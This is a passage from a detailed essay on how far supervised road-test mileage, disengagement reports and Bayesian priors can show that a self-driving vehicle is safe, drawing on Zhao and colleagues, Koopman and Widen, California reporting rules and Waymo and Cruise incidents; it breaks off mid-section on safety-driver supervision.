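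Zhao and colleagues also warn that no single prior is the worst for every question. A prior chosen to minimize confidence in a bound on the failure rate can give too optimistic an estimate for the next drive. An earlier theorem that they cite gives the worst case for that drive. Suppose the developer is 90% confident before the test that the vehicle in the example fails at most once in a million drives. After the 1,000 clean drives, the chance of a failure on the next one is at most about 1 in 25,000. In this worst case, the remaining 10% of the prior probability lies at a rate of roughly one failure in 960 drives, which is high enough to matter for the next drive but low enough that the vehicle had a fair chance of passing the test. With only 10% prior confidence, the highest chance is about 1 in 900, slightly worse than under Laplace's rule. The fleet of 100 vehicles would therefore have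 up to 0.04 expected failures on its first day with 90% prior confidence and up to 1.1 with 10%.

### What could justify 90%?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from simulation and from a safety subsystem, such as a simple monitor that brings the vehicle to a safe stop when the main software has a problem. If the monitor uses no machine learning, engineers can check it with conventional methods. This is a sensible way to build a vehicle, but a factor of 100 is a lot to expect from it.

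Suppose that once every 100,000 miles, the main software gets into a situation that would kill someone unless the monitor intervened. To reach the goal, the monitor could miss only one such situation in about 92,000. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. If the monitor failed that often, there would be one death per billion miles. That would be a remarkable achievement, about 11 times better than human drivers, but well short of 100 times. The calculation also assumes that the monitor can detect a pedestrian whom the main software overlooks as easily as any other, but darkness or heavy rain could cause both to miss the same person.

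The developer could instead point to its track record. If its methods have always produced systems that met such a goal, the new one probably meets it too. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule to this argument, counting whole systems instead of drives. After n successes out of n, the chance that the next system also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight earlier successes. Each of those eight systems would have to be known to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and showing this for one system would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. The new system would also have to resemble the old ones in whatever made them safe, and Littlewood and Strigini say software has no accepted measure of such similarity.

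A prior confidence that is too high makes the final confidence too high as well. If the evidence supports a prior confidence of only 50%, the 69 million miles raise it to 68%, but a developer who started from 90% will report 95%. Zhao and colleagues use the 90% as an illustration and concede that how to support such strong beliefs still needs investigation.

Claiming that the system is ten times safer than human drivers, rather than 100 times, would be much easier to defend and would hardly lengthen the test. With 90% confidence in a factor of ten, the formula requires 76 million miles without a death, compared with 69 million for a factor of 100. With the same confidence in a factor of two, it requires 137 million.

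### Nobody asks this of a teenager

A developer may ask why 10,000 miles are not enough for a machine when human learners get a license after one short road test. Brad Templeton argues in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* (2017) that nobody could test people to the standard in the RAND study. He estimates that the average driver goes 40 to 50 years between accidents reported to the police, so no practical road test could measure a learner's accident rate.

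Much of the answer, as Templeton recognizes, is that examiners presume a teenager will drive about as well as other teenagers. An examiner who had never met a human being and started from Laplace's prior would, after one ten-mile drive without a failure, put the chance of a failure on the next drive at one in three. We find that ridiculous because learners have much the same eyesight, reflexes and wish to stay alive as the millions who learned before them.

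This reply explains why a short test can be enough for people, but it does not make the license a standard of safety. Examiners know that new drivers crash more than experienced ones. Templeton says one could argue that new drivers are not safe enough, and that society lets them drive because it knows no other way to produce experienced drivers. A developer can fairly object to a rule that lets teenagers drive despite a known high risk but requires near certainty that a machine's risk is low.

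However, the developer, unlike the teenager, can keep a safety driver in the car while the evidence accumulates. A wrong decision about a driving system also has larger consequences than one about a single teenager, because a fault in the system is present in every vehicle that runs the same software. A fleet of 100 cars, each making ten drives a day, covers 3.65 million miles a year, far more than any teenager.

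Templeton proposes an easier test, in which the developer shows that the system is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, rather than that it is better. Ruling out a death rate ten times the human one takes 27.5 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, and ruling out ten times the average car's crash rate takes about 90,000 miles without a crash. A developer could drive 90,000 miles before launch. But the 10,000 miles in the example rule out only crash rates more than about 90 times the average, so the vehicle does not pass even this easier test.

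The comparison with learners favors driving systems more as their record grows, because two vehicles with the same hardware and software differ very little, unlike two teenagers. Once such vehicles have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, we should presume that a new copy running the same version in similar places is safe, at least as readily as we do for a new human driver. The vehicle in the example has no such predecessors, so its developer has to justify that presumption with other evidence.

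## What does an absence of interventions leave unrecorded?

A test drive without interventions was free of errors only if the safety driver missed none. Safety drivers do miss errors, and the errors they miss often have no consequences.

Suppose a test vehicle makes ten dangerous errors in 100,000 miles, such as driving through a red light or drifting into the oncoming lane. The safety driver notices four of them in time and takes over. The driver misses the other six, which do no harm only because the road happens to be empty. The log shows four interventions, or one per 25,000 miles, although the vehicle makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles on average.

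A less attentive driver might miss all ten. If somebody is in the way one time in 20, there is a 60% chance that all ten errors pass without a collision. The log then shows 100,000 miles with no intervention and no crash. Yet with nobody in the driver's seat, this vehicle's errors would cause a collision about once every 200,000 miles. The average American car is in a police-reported crash, whatever the cause, once every 301,000 miles.

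At this error rate, a run of 10,000 miles contains one dangerous error on average. With the more attentive driver, 67% of such runs would end without an intervention, but only 37% would be free of dangerous errors. So after a run without an intervention, there is a 45% chance that the vehicle made at least one dangerous error that nobody noticed.

Strictly speaking, the six errors on the empty road were not failures, since they would have hurt nobody even without a safety driver. The same share of errors will pass harmlessly in future if the roads stay as empty, but the developer still doesn't know how high the rate of harm is. A record of 100,000 miles without a collision only rules out, at 95% confidence, a rate above one collision per 33,000 miles. Someone who knew about all ten errors, and how often the road is empty, could estimate the rate at one per 200,000 miles. They would also know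 what to repair, and would expect more collisions on busier streets.

Missed errors also raise the upper bound. If the safety driver notices a share s of the dangerous errors, 1,000 drives without an intervention put the 95% upper bound on the rate of *noticed* errors at one in 334 drives. Dividing by s gives the bound for all dangerous errors, which is one in 134 drives if the driver notices four in ten. If s is unknown, the log of interventions gives no bound on the rate of all dangerous errors.

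### How the log and the driving come apart

| What happens | What the log of interventions shows |
|---|---|
| The vehicle runs a red light at an empty junction while the safety driver is checking a screen | Nothing |
| The safety driver sees the red light only after the vehicle has crossed | Nothing, because there is no longer a reason to take over |
| The vehicle clips a parked car before the safety driver can react | Nothing, though the company must report the crash separately |
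| The safety driver takes over from a system that would have coped | One intervention |
| The company tests at five on a Sunday morning | Probably nothing, because there is hardly any traffic |

Some test vehicles switch off automated mode themselves when they detect a fault. The errors most likely to go unrecorded are therefore those that the vehicle does not detect and the safety driver does not recognize as dangerous.

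Needless takeovers, by contrast, make a driving system look worse than it is. Zhao and colleagues mention safety drivers who take over because they doubt that the system can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern, or because the ride is uncomfortable. Needless takeovers and missed errors cannot be assumed to roughly cancel out, because both depend on how readily a driver takes over. Drivers who wait to be sure will log fewer needless takeovers than those who act at the first doubt, but they will also be late more often.

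A run of 1,000 drives without even an unnecessary takeover is slightly suspicious. Either the safety driver never doubted the vehicle in 10,000 miles on public roads, or the driver had doubts and was slow to act on them.

### California's disengagement reports

California has required companies to report disengagements since 2014, and for years people quoted its annual reports when they compared self-driving cars. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the automated mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control.

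If a safety driver takes the wheel to pass a double-parked truck, somebody at the company has to judge whether safe operation "required" it. Even the California DMV read its own rule more broadly than the definition, as covering precautionary and routine takeovers too. Two companies with identical vehicles and drivers could publish very different numbers if one followed the definition and the other followed the DMV's reading.

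Developers disliked the reports because a harmless takeover counted as much as a narrow escape. They told the DMV that they were overreporting routine events unrelated to safety. Critics of the industry wanted more data. In its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) objected that the state's reports were limited in scope and came out only once a year. The reports also left out vehicles in commercial service. Reported test mileage fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, which the authority attributes mainly to Waymo's shift from testing to commercial service.

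In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), which presents the reports for the year to November 2025, the California DMV warns against comparing companies, saying it did not design the reports for that purpose. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog compared them anyway. It noted that Nuro's disengagements had risen from 103 to 244 in a year and said the data "isn't exactly a vote of confidence" in the robotaxi that Nuro is developing with Uber and Lucid. The group may be right about the robotaxi, but more miles, harder streets or more cautious safety drivers can also raise the count.

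According to Zhao and colleagues, treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety gives companies an incentive to improve the rate instead of safety. A company can do this without changing the vehicle, by testing on quieter streets or classing more takeovers as precautionary. Telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over also improves the rate, but it makes the test more dangerous for everyone nearby. A company whose drivers take over early will look worse, even though other road users should want early takeovers during a test.

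The San Francisco authority would still use disengagements as one measure for deciding whether a company may operate with fewer restrictions. It says its framework is meant to manage risk rather than prove safety. Disengagements are easier to defend for that purpose, because a sudden rise is a good reason to investigate, even if a fall is only weak evidence of safety.

### What companies must report now

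New rules took effect on April 28, 2026, and replaced the disengagement reports. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets August 26, 2026 as the start of monthly reporting, so there is little data yet. For vehicles with a safety driver, companies must report their mileage and the following events:

| Event | When a company must report it | A dangerous error that it misses |
|---|---|---|
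| System failure | The safety driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | One that the safety driver does not notice |
| Hard braking | The driving system cuts the speed by at least 3 meters per second (7 mph), braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | One in which the vehicle should have braked but did not |
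| Crash | The crash meets the federal reporting criteria | One on an empty road |
| Police notice | An officer issues a notice for an alleged traffic violation (since July 2026) | One that no officer sees |

This is an improvement, mainly because the last three reports don't depend on the safety driver. If the vehicle in the example had no interventions but often braked hard, the reports would still show braking that the developer should explain. The last published draft of the rules, from January 2026, also includes a question about what object triggered the braking, and one possible answer is that the system recognized no object.

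The report on system failures still covers only cases where a person took over, so, like the old one, it omits errors that nobody noticed. The company must now also decide which takeovers count as system failures. The wording doesn't make clear whether a takeover counts if nothing malfunctioned but the system misjudged a cyclist's speed.

California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) has fields for the date, time, place and causes of these failures, but not for what would have happened without the takeover or which software version was driving. The state's draft had a section on disengagements that would have required the version number, but the state removed it. Readers need that number to tell whether an update made the vehicle better or worse.

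### A falling rate and the latest update

Developers often show that their disengagement rate has fallen year after year. Statisticians can extend such a trend with models they developed for software that improves as engineers find and fix its faults. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted several of these models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found that correcting for past errors improved the forecasts. They recommend the models for planning road tests but reject their use for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough.

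They mainly argue that a falling trend in failures does not mean that every update was an improvement. Safety today depends on the version now on the road, and the latest update may not have followed the trend. A model that extrapolates from earlier data can't reflect this until the next failures occur sooner than it predicted.

For example, suppose that necessary takeovers fall from 20 per 100,000 miles to 10 and then to 5 over three versions of the software. If the trend continued, the rate for the fourth version would be 2.5, but the update introduces a new error and the true rate is 10, four times the forecast. The vehicle still has a 37% chance of driving its next 10,000 miles without a takeover, compared with 78% if the forecast were right. A developer who sees no takeovers in that distance may well mistake this for confirmation of the forecast.

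Even if a developer's first ten updates all made the vehicle better, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will not. The falling rate does not even show that all ten were improvements, because a few bad updates among many good ones can also produce it.

The intervention rate can also fall while the vehicle gets worse. Zhao and colleagues expect that as the driving system improves, safety drivers will become less likely to notice trouble or to believe they need to act. Suppose an update raises the number of dangerous errors from 10 to 15 per 100,000 miles, while the share the driver notices falls from 40% to 20%. Interventions then fall from four to three per 100,000 miles, and the company reports a 25% improvement.

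To use the trend as evidence of safety, a developer would need good reason to believe that every update reduces the rate of hazardous failures. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet made a good argument for this and that making one may be impossible. Restricting how the system learns might help, and so might testing each new version in simulation and against a library of past errors before release.

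They see more promise in using the trend as a source of prior confidence for conservative Bayesian inference. The developer would first have to remove needless takeovers from the data and add the dangerous errors that nobody noticed. It would also have to show that predictions the model makes with 99% confidence are right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked these models at such high levels of confidence.

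### Replaying takeovers in simulation

A developer can try to separate necessary takeovers from needless ones by simulating what the driving system would have done if the safety driver had not intervened. Engineers load a recording of the seconds before the takeover into a simulator and let the driving system continue from there. If the simulated vehicle hits something, they count the takeover as necessary.

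Suppose that, in the 100,000 miles with ten dangerous errors, the more attentive driver caught four of the errors and also took over 16 times without need. The log would then contain 20 interventions, and a perfect replay of them would show which four were needed. It would not reveal the six errors that the driver missed.

In practice, replaying an event without the safety driver's intervention requires a model of how other people behave. If the driver braked for a pedestrian stepping off the curb, the recording shows only what the pedestrian did in front of a braking car. In the replay the car may keep going, so the model has to supply the pedestrian's next steps. The replay ends harmlessly if the model assumes that pedestrians jump back, but in a collision if it assumes that they keep walking. The developer chooses the model and benefits when the replay ends harmlessly.

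The simulator must also reproduce the sensors and brakes accurately, and the engineers must run the software version that was in use when the safety driver took over. Running a newer version would show whether they have fixed the problem, but not whether the takeover was needed.

The California DMV's January draft requires companies to report a system failure that led to a takeover, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover. This seems right, since a company could otherwise leave failures out of its reports by adjusting how its simulation models pedestrians.

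For the vehicle with 1,000 clean drives, this method is no help, because there are no takeovers to replay.

### Searching the rest of the log for near misses

That vehicle's developer can instead search all 10,000 miles of recordings for errors that nobody acted on. Software can flag every moment when the vehicle braked hard or came within, say, a second of hitting something, and people can review those moments.

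Such a search finds only the kinds of trouble its criteria describe. On an empty road the vehicle doesn't come close to anyone and may have no reason to brake, so a search for close calls would miss all six harmless errors. To find them, the developer must also look for bad driving that endangered nobody, such as crossing a stop line on red.

A developer can find an error only if the recorded data shows it. If the driving system did not detect a pedestrian, its list of nearby objects will not include that person, and searching the list will not reveal the error. The developer has to examine the raw camera and sensor data with different software or human reviewers, and even they may overlook a person the cameras barely captured in the dark.

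If the safety driver intervened during a test, the developer can use those interventions to estimate how many errors escaped everyone. Suppose the driver caught four dangerous errors in the 100,000 miles, and reviewers who don't know about the interventions find five, including two of those four. The reviewers found half of the errors the driver caught. If they also found half of the errors the driver missed, there were ten in all, three of which nobody found. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in the next catch. The estimate assumes that the errors the driver missed are no harder for the reviewers to find than the ones the driver caught. Some errors are probably hard for both to find, in which case the true total is higher.

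With no interventions to compare against, the developer can still test the reviewers by mixing in recordings of known errors from earlier software versions. If the reviewers find 45 out of 50, and find no dangerous errors in the 1,000 drives without intervention, the 95% upper bound on such errors is about one in 300 drives, close to the one in 334 that a perfect search would give. But this assumes that the new version's errors are as easy to spot as the known ones. They may be harder to spot, because the known errors are all ones that somebody has already noticed.

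## Do past test drives represent later driving?

Even a record of every error in the 1,000 drives would describe only the software and roads used in those drives. The calculations so far apply to later drives only if the driving system and conditions stay the same. In their paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues treat test miles as a random sample of traffic situations, in which each situation occurs as often as it does in ordinary operation. If the developer then changes the software or sends the vehicle somewhere else, the sample no longer matches the later driving.

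### After a software update

A vehicle that makes ten drives a day takes 100 days to complete 1,000, and its developer will probably update the software in that time. Suppose the version proposed for driverless operation made only the last 200 drives. If only those count, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one in 67 drives instead of one in 334. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) takes the strict view that a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles.

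That seems too strict for an update that corrects one street on a map, but outsiders can't easily tell which updates are harmless. Waymo describes a harmful one, involving school buses, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's software had long included features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly registered that they were blocking it and drove past it while children could still be crossing.

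Waymo deployed this release widely in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on September 22. Police issued 12 citations between September 25 and November 14. Waymo corrected the software in all affected vehicles by November 17 and recalled 3,067 of them in December. Waymo knew of no collisions.

If this account is right, more supervised driving on the earlier versions would not have revealed the error, because those versions did not make it. Waymo's roughly 100 million driverless miles did not reveal it either. Supervised driving on the new version could have, but 10,000 ordinary miles probably would not have been enough. If each of the 3,067 vehicles drove 100 miles a day, which is only a guess, the fleet covered about 15 million miles in those seven weeks, or 1.3 million per citation. Even if there were ten violations for every citation, a 10,000-mile run would have had less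 than an 8% chance of including a violation. A few weeks of driving along school bus routes while the buses were running would have been a much better test.

Waymo's account may also be incomplete. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine illegal passes by Waymo vehicles since May 2025, which was three months before the release. Violations in Austin also continued after the recall. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026).

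At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the assistant's mistake was hardly unusual. A test in which the safety driver resolves such doubts from the driver's seat would not show how well remote assistants resolve them.

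### In another city or another season

A vehicle can become more dangerous when it moves to a new city, even if the vehicle itself doesn't change. Suppose a vehicle fails once in 2,000 drives in the suburbs and once in 50 downtown, and only 10 of its 1,000 test drives are downtown. It has an even chance of completing the test without a failure. If it does, the upper bound of one failure in 334 drives is correct for the tested mix of drives, where the true rate is about one in 1,440. But if half its drives in commercial service are downtown, it will fail on average once in 98 drives.

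The developer could prevent this by testing the two areas separately. It would then be clear that ten downtown drives without intervention show very little. The developer could also separate drives by other conditions that affect safety, such as darkness or snow, but each further division leaves fewer drives in each group.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of using summer tests to predict winter failures. A run of 100 days covers about one season, and some conditions are rare even in the right season. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that a flooded creek in San Antonio carried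 the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescue from high water in the same city on April 4.

Ordinary supervised driving would probably not have revealed this error, because little of it is on flooded roads. A safety driver who did come to a flooded road would have braked well before the water, so the log would not show whether the car would have stopped by itself. A test with a shallow basin of water on a track would have shown this more easily.

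Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. A developer can sensibly make old test miles relevant again by removing untested conditions from the service until it has tested them. But this requires someone to recognize the dangerous conditions beforehand, which in San Antonio happened only after the second car was in the water.

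### Many situations, each of them rare

A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume or a mattress sliding off a truck may be too rare to matter much alone. But there are so many such situations that together they can make up most of the risk that remains after testing.

Suppose a driving system gets 1,000 kinds of situation wrong, and each occurs once in 100 million miles on average. The vehicle then fails once in 100,000 miles, and there is a 90% chance that none of these situations will occur in a 10,000-mile test. In a million miles of testing, the developer will encounter about ten of them. If it corrects how the system handles all ten, 990 remain and the vehicle fails once in 101,000 miles, which reduces the risk by 1%.

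Another vehicle might have a single error that also causes a failure once in 100,000 miles. The two vehicles are equally dangerous before the test, but a million test miles will almost certainly expose the single error, and repairing it removes the whole risk.

The upper bound applies to the total failure rate, whether that rate comes from one error or from 1,000, as long as the miles are a fair sample. But when there are many rare errors, a developer is less likely to find every problem just by driving more. A developer can search for rare situations deliberately, but Zhao and colleagues warn that finding many errors this way may not make a vehicle much safer, because repairing a few frequent errors can help more than repairing many very rare ones.

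*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the best-known failure of a driverless vehicle in an unusual situation, the Cruise crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of the robotaxi, which braked hard but struck the pedestrian too, then stopped. The software then lost track of the pedestrian, and the car pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. The pedestrian ended up pinned under the rear of the car.

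The company presented this as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. Koopman and Widen answer that a vehicle should not move after hitting someone until it has established where that person is. Both have a point. Supervised miles would almost certainly not have revealed the error, because crashes that injure anyone are rare and very few of the injured end up under a car. Even if such a crash had happened in a test, the safety driver would very likely have kept the car still after the impact, so nobody would have seen the second, worse part. However, an engineer could have asked what the robotaxi does after it hits a pedestrian without imagining the first car. Pulling over afterwards was a general response that Cruise could have examined without waiting for a collision.

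In a smaller but similar case, Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 after a collision involving a car that had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection before something briefly hid the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6. Supervised drives include few intersections with an officer in the road, and fewer where the officer is hidden at a critical moment. More supervised drives would probably not have helped, but a few hours on a closed course with an actor playing the officer might have.

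### Failures of many vehicles at once

The standard model also assumes that a failure on one drive doesn't change the chance of a failure on another. This is roughly true of punctures but not of power cuts, which can affect every vehicle in the city during the same hour.

Suppose each of a fleet's 100 vehicles makes ten drives a day, and on average once in 100 days something happens in the city that makes every vehicle fail once. That is 100 failures in 100,000 drives, or one in 1,000. If the failures were independent, the chance of 1,000 drives without a failure would be 37%. But if the fleet makes all 1,000 drives in a single day, the chance is 99%, because the drives fail only if the event happens that day. A run without failures is then almost no evidence about such events. If a single vehicle makes the 1,000 drives over 100 days, the chance is again 37%. Developers who count drives should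 therefore also report how many days they cover.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The harm was blocked traffic, possibly including fire engines, rather than a crash.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The company suspended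 the service and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

A method can work well for years and then fail when demand rises. Suppose that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. During a power cut they receive 40. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so a car that asks for help after half an hour must wait half an hour for an answer. These numbers are invented, but any service with a fixed staff falls behind when requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them.

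This explanation is Waymo's own and may be incomplete. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which could have kept some cars from reaching anyone. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

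More supervised miles would not have revealed the problem. A test car at a dark signal would have requested confirmation, received it within seconds and driven on, and the drive would have gone into the log as a success. The failure arose only when many cars in the fleet sent requests at once. Waymo could have found it by simulating hundreds of simultaneous requests. Koopman and Widen had published a warning the year before the power cut. They described robotaxis stranded together after a concert overloaded the phone network, and asked what a power cut or an earthquake would do.

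Waymo cars also failed in clusters at freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five cases on April 19, 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Failures would almost never cluster like this if they were independent. Cars with the same software respond in much the same way to the same cones, so the error recurs until someone removes the cones or stops the fleet.

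Waymo probably would have discovered that its cars could enter closed freeway lanes if it had tested them with safety drivers on freeways with closures. Road authorities often close lanes and plan many closures in advance, so a test team can seek them out. Waymo had updated all its driverless cars by June 29, but its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times from October 1, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three of these entries were on November 9, three days after Waymo had restricted its operating conditions to keep the cars away from closures. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from these entries.

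### How much of the old mileage still counts?

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the miles driven before a change should count afterward, since discarding them and counting them in full both seem wrong. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst prior that the developer's stated beliefs allow.

As in the earlier calculation, the developer starts out 90% confident that its system is 100 times safer than human drivers. After 69 million miles in city A without a death, it is 95% confident that the system is no deadlier than human drivers. The developer now wants to make the same claim about city B, where it has not driven yet, and needs to know how many miles it must drive there without a death. It already has some confidence that the system is no more dangerous in B than in A. The calculation is the same if A and B are an old and a new version of the software.

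Zhao and colleagues find that the developer needs no further miles if it is certain that B is no more dangerous, about 19 million if it is 99% confident, and about 170 million if it is 80% confident. Their formula puts the last figure nearer 177 million and also yields the rest of this table:

| Confidence that B is no more dangerous than A | Miles needed in B after 69 million in A | Miles needed in B without any in A | Miles saved by driving in A |
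|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 69 million | 69 million |
| 99% | 19 million | 79 million | 60 million |
| 95% | 72 million | 112 million | 40 million |
| 80% | 177 million | 194 million | 17 million |

The bottom row looks absurd. The developer has 69 million clean miles in A and good reason to think B is no worse, yet it must drive more than twice as far in B as it did in A. To see why, consider the worst prior that fits its beliefs when it is 80% confident:

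- With 70% probability, the system is 100 times safer than human drivers in both cities.
- With 10% probability, it is slightly deadlier than human drivers in both.
- With 20% probability, it is almost perfect in A but slightly deadlier than human drivers in B.

Before the first mile, the developer was 90% confident that the system was safe in city A and 70% confident that it was safe in city B. Driving 69 million miles in A without a death makes it about half as likely that the system is deadly in both cities. But those miles are no evidence against the system being dangerous only in B, because such a system would also have had a clean record in A. The developer's confidence about B therefore rises only to 74%, and any further increase has to come from driving in B.

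The developer would do better to ignore A and assess B from scratch, with 69 million miles, only if it were 90% confident in the system's safety in B. It has stated such confidence only about A. If it has equally good evidence about B, it should use that evidence.

At 80% confidence, the developer needs at least about 161 million miles in B, however far the system has driven in A. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles in A raise that requirement, to about 258 million miles after 10 billion in A. A system that meets the goal would have caused about one death in those 10 billion miles, so a perfect record makes it more likely that the system is almost perfect in A. Under the worst prior, a system that is almost perfect in A is dangerous in B. One can reasonably find that prior far-fetched, but to exclude it, the developer has to explain why a system that is excellent in A could not be bad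 in B.

Developers can reply that most updates improve the system and that regression tests catch many of those that don't. These tests repeat known situations with each new version to check that it still handles them. The calculation also concerns the overall death rate, which doesn't rise if an update introduces one error but removes a worse one.

This reply is a strong one. Suppose that one update in five makes the system more dangerous overall, and that regression tests stop 90% of those updates and none of the others. An update that passes then has a 97.6% chance of being no more dangerous than the previous version. The new version needs about 41 million miles instead of 177 million, and the old driving saves 51 million miles, which is three quarters of the distance driven with the old version. If the tests stop only half of the bad updates, the old driving saves 26 million miles.

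However, the developer must justify the nine in ten figure. Regression tests consist of situations that somebody thought to include, and the school bus error arose when a new prediction method interacted with an old feature for keeping out of the way. Tests that catch most familiar errors may still miss errors caused by such combinations. The developer could instead rely on its record of past updates, but by Laplace's rule, it would need 98 updates in a row that are known to have made nothing worse to be 99% confident in the next one.

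The distances are shorter for reported crashes. After an update, a developer that has driven the 227,000 crash-free miles calculated earlier needs another 62,000 miles if it is 99% confident in the new version, and 581,000 if it is 80% confident. For deaths, even 19 million miles would take 100 vehicles more than ten months of driving day and night. Waymo began correcting its faulty school bus software 11 weeks after releasing it. A developer that updates its software at a similar pace would replace the new version long before finishing this test.

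The simple safety subsystem that Zhao and colleagues propose as a source of prior confidence could also make more of the miles driven before a software update usable as evidence about the updated vehicle. If the subsystem prevents most of the harm and stays the same between versions, the vehicle's overall failure rate may change little when the main software changes. But an update can change the kinds of error the subsystem has to catch, and its past performance only shows how well it caught the earlier kinds.

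## Does a safety driver still reduce risk when interventions are rare?

While there is little evidence about a new version or a new city, the developer can keep a safety driver in the car. But after 1,000 drives without an intervention, the driver in the example has spent 400 hours (10,000 miles at 25 miles per hour) watching a car that never seemed to need help. Few people would be as alert by then as on their first day, and the developer may argue that a less alert driver is no longer worth having.

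Whether the driver still reduces risk depends on three quantities:

- f is the failure rate per mile.
- s is supervision effectiveness, the share of failures that the driver notices in time and keeps from causing harm.
- c is the rate of crashes that supervision itself causes, for example when a driver grabs the wheel without need and hits another car.

If nobody outside the car prevents a crash either, then

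crashes per mile with a safety driver = f(1 − s) + c

crashes per mile without one = f

The product f(1 − s) also appears in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019). The formulas leave out crashes that other road users cause, because most of those happen with or without a safety driver.

The driver reduces crashes if f is larger than f(1 − s) + c, which simplifies to fs > c. This means the driver must prevent more crashes than supervision causes. The developer should make this comparison separately for each kind of harm, because a scraped bumper after a needless swerve doesn't cancel out a prevented death.

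Suppose for now that supervision causes no crashes. An early version of the driving system fails once in 10,000 miles, and an alert driver catches 99% of the failures, so the supervised car crashes once in a million miles. A later version fails only once in 50,000 miles, but the driver has less to do, pays less attention and catches only 90%. The supervised car now crashes once in 500,000 miles. Its crash rate has doubled even though the system fails a fifth as often, because the share of failures that the driver misses has risen tenfold, from 1% to 10%.

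Without anyone at the wheel, the later version would crash once every 50,000 miles, ten times as often as with the inattentive driver, so that driver still prevents one crash every 55,600 miles. Removing the driver would reduce crashes only if supervision caused more than one crash every 55,600 miles. That is over five times the rate of police-reported crashes for the average American car. Fading attention alone therefore doesn't justify removing the driver, though it is a reason to improve supervision.

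A 10,000-mile run without a failure also does not show that the safety driver is useless, since even this version would usually get that far without one.

### Better cars, worse supervision

Koopman and Osyk argue that a person's ability to supervise changes with the failure rate, and that it gets harder for the supervisor to assure safety as the system matures. Their account has five regions:

1. The car fails dangerously every few seconds. Nobody should test it on public roads.
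2. The car drives well most of the time but fails fairly often. The driver expects trouble within minutes and stays alert, so the main risks are a wrong response and tiredness.
3. Failures are rare enough for attention to drift, but still common enough to hurt people. This is the most dangerous region.
4. Failures are very rare, and the car detects most of them early enough to warn the driver. Even a fairly inattentive driver can then handle them.
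5. The car practically never fails. The driver is there in case that belief is wrong, and it is hard to know how well such a driver would react.

Both versions in the example above fall in the third region. At 25 miles per hour, a safety driver would go an average of 400 hours between failures with the early version and 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work, with the later one.

The account describes a pattern without measured values. These invented figures show how it could play out, again with no crashes caused by supervision:

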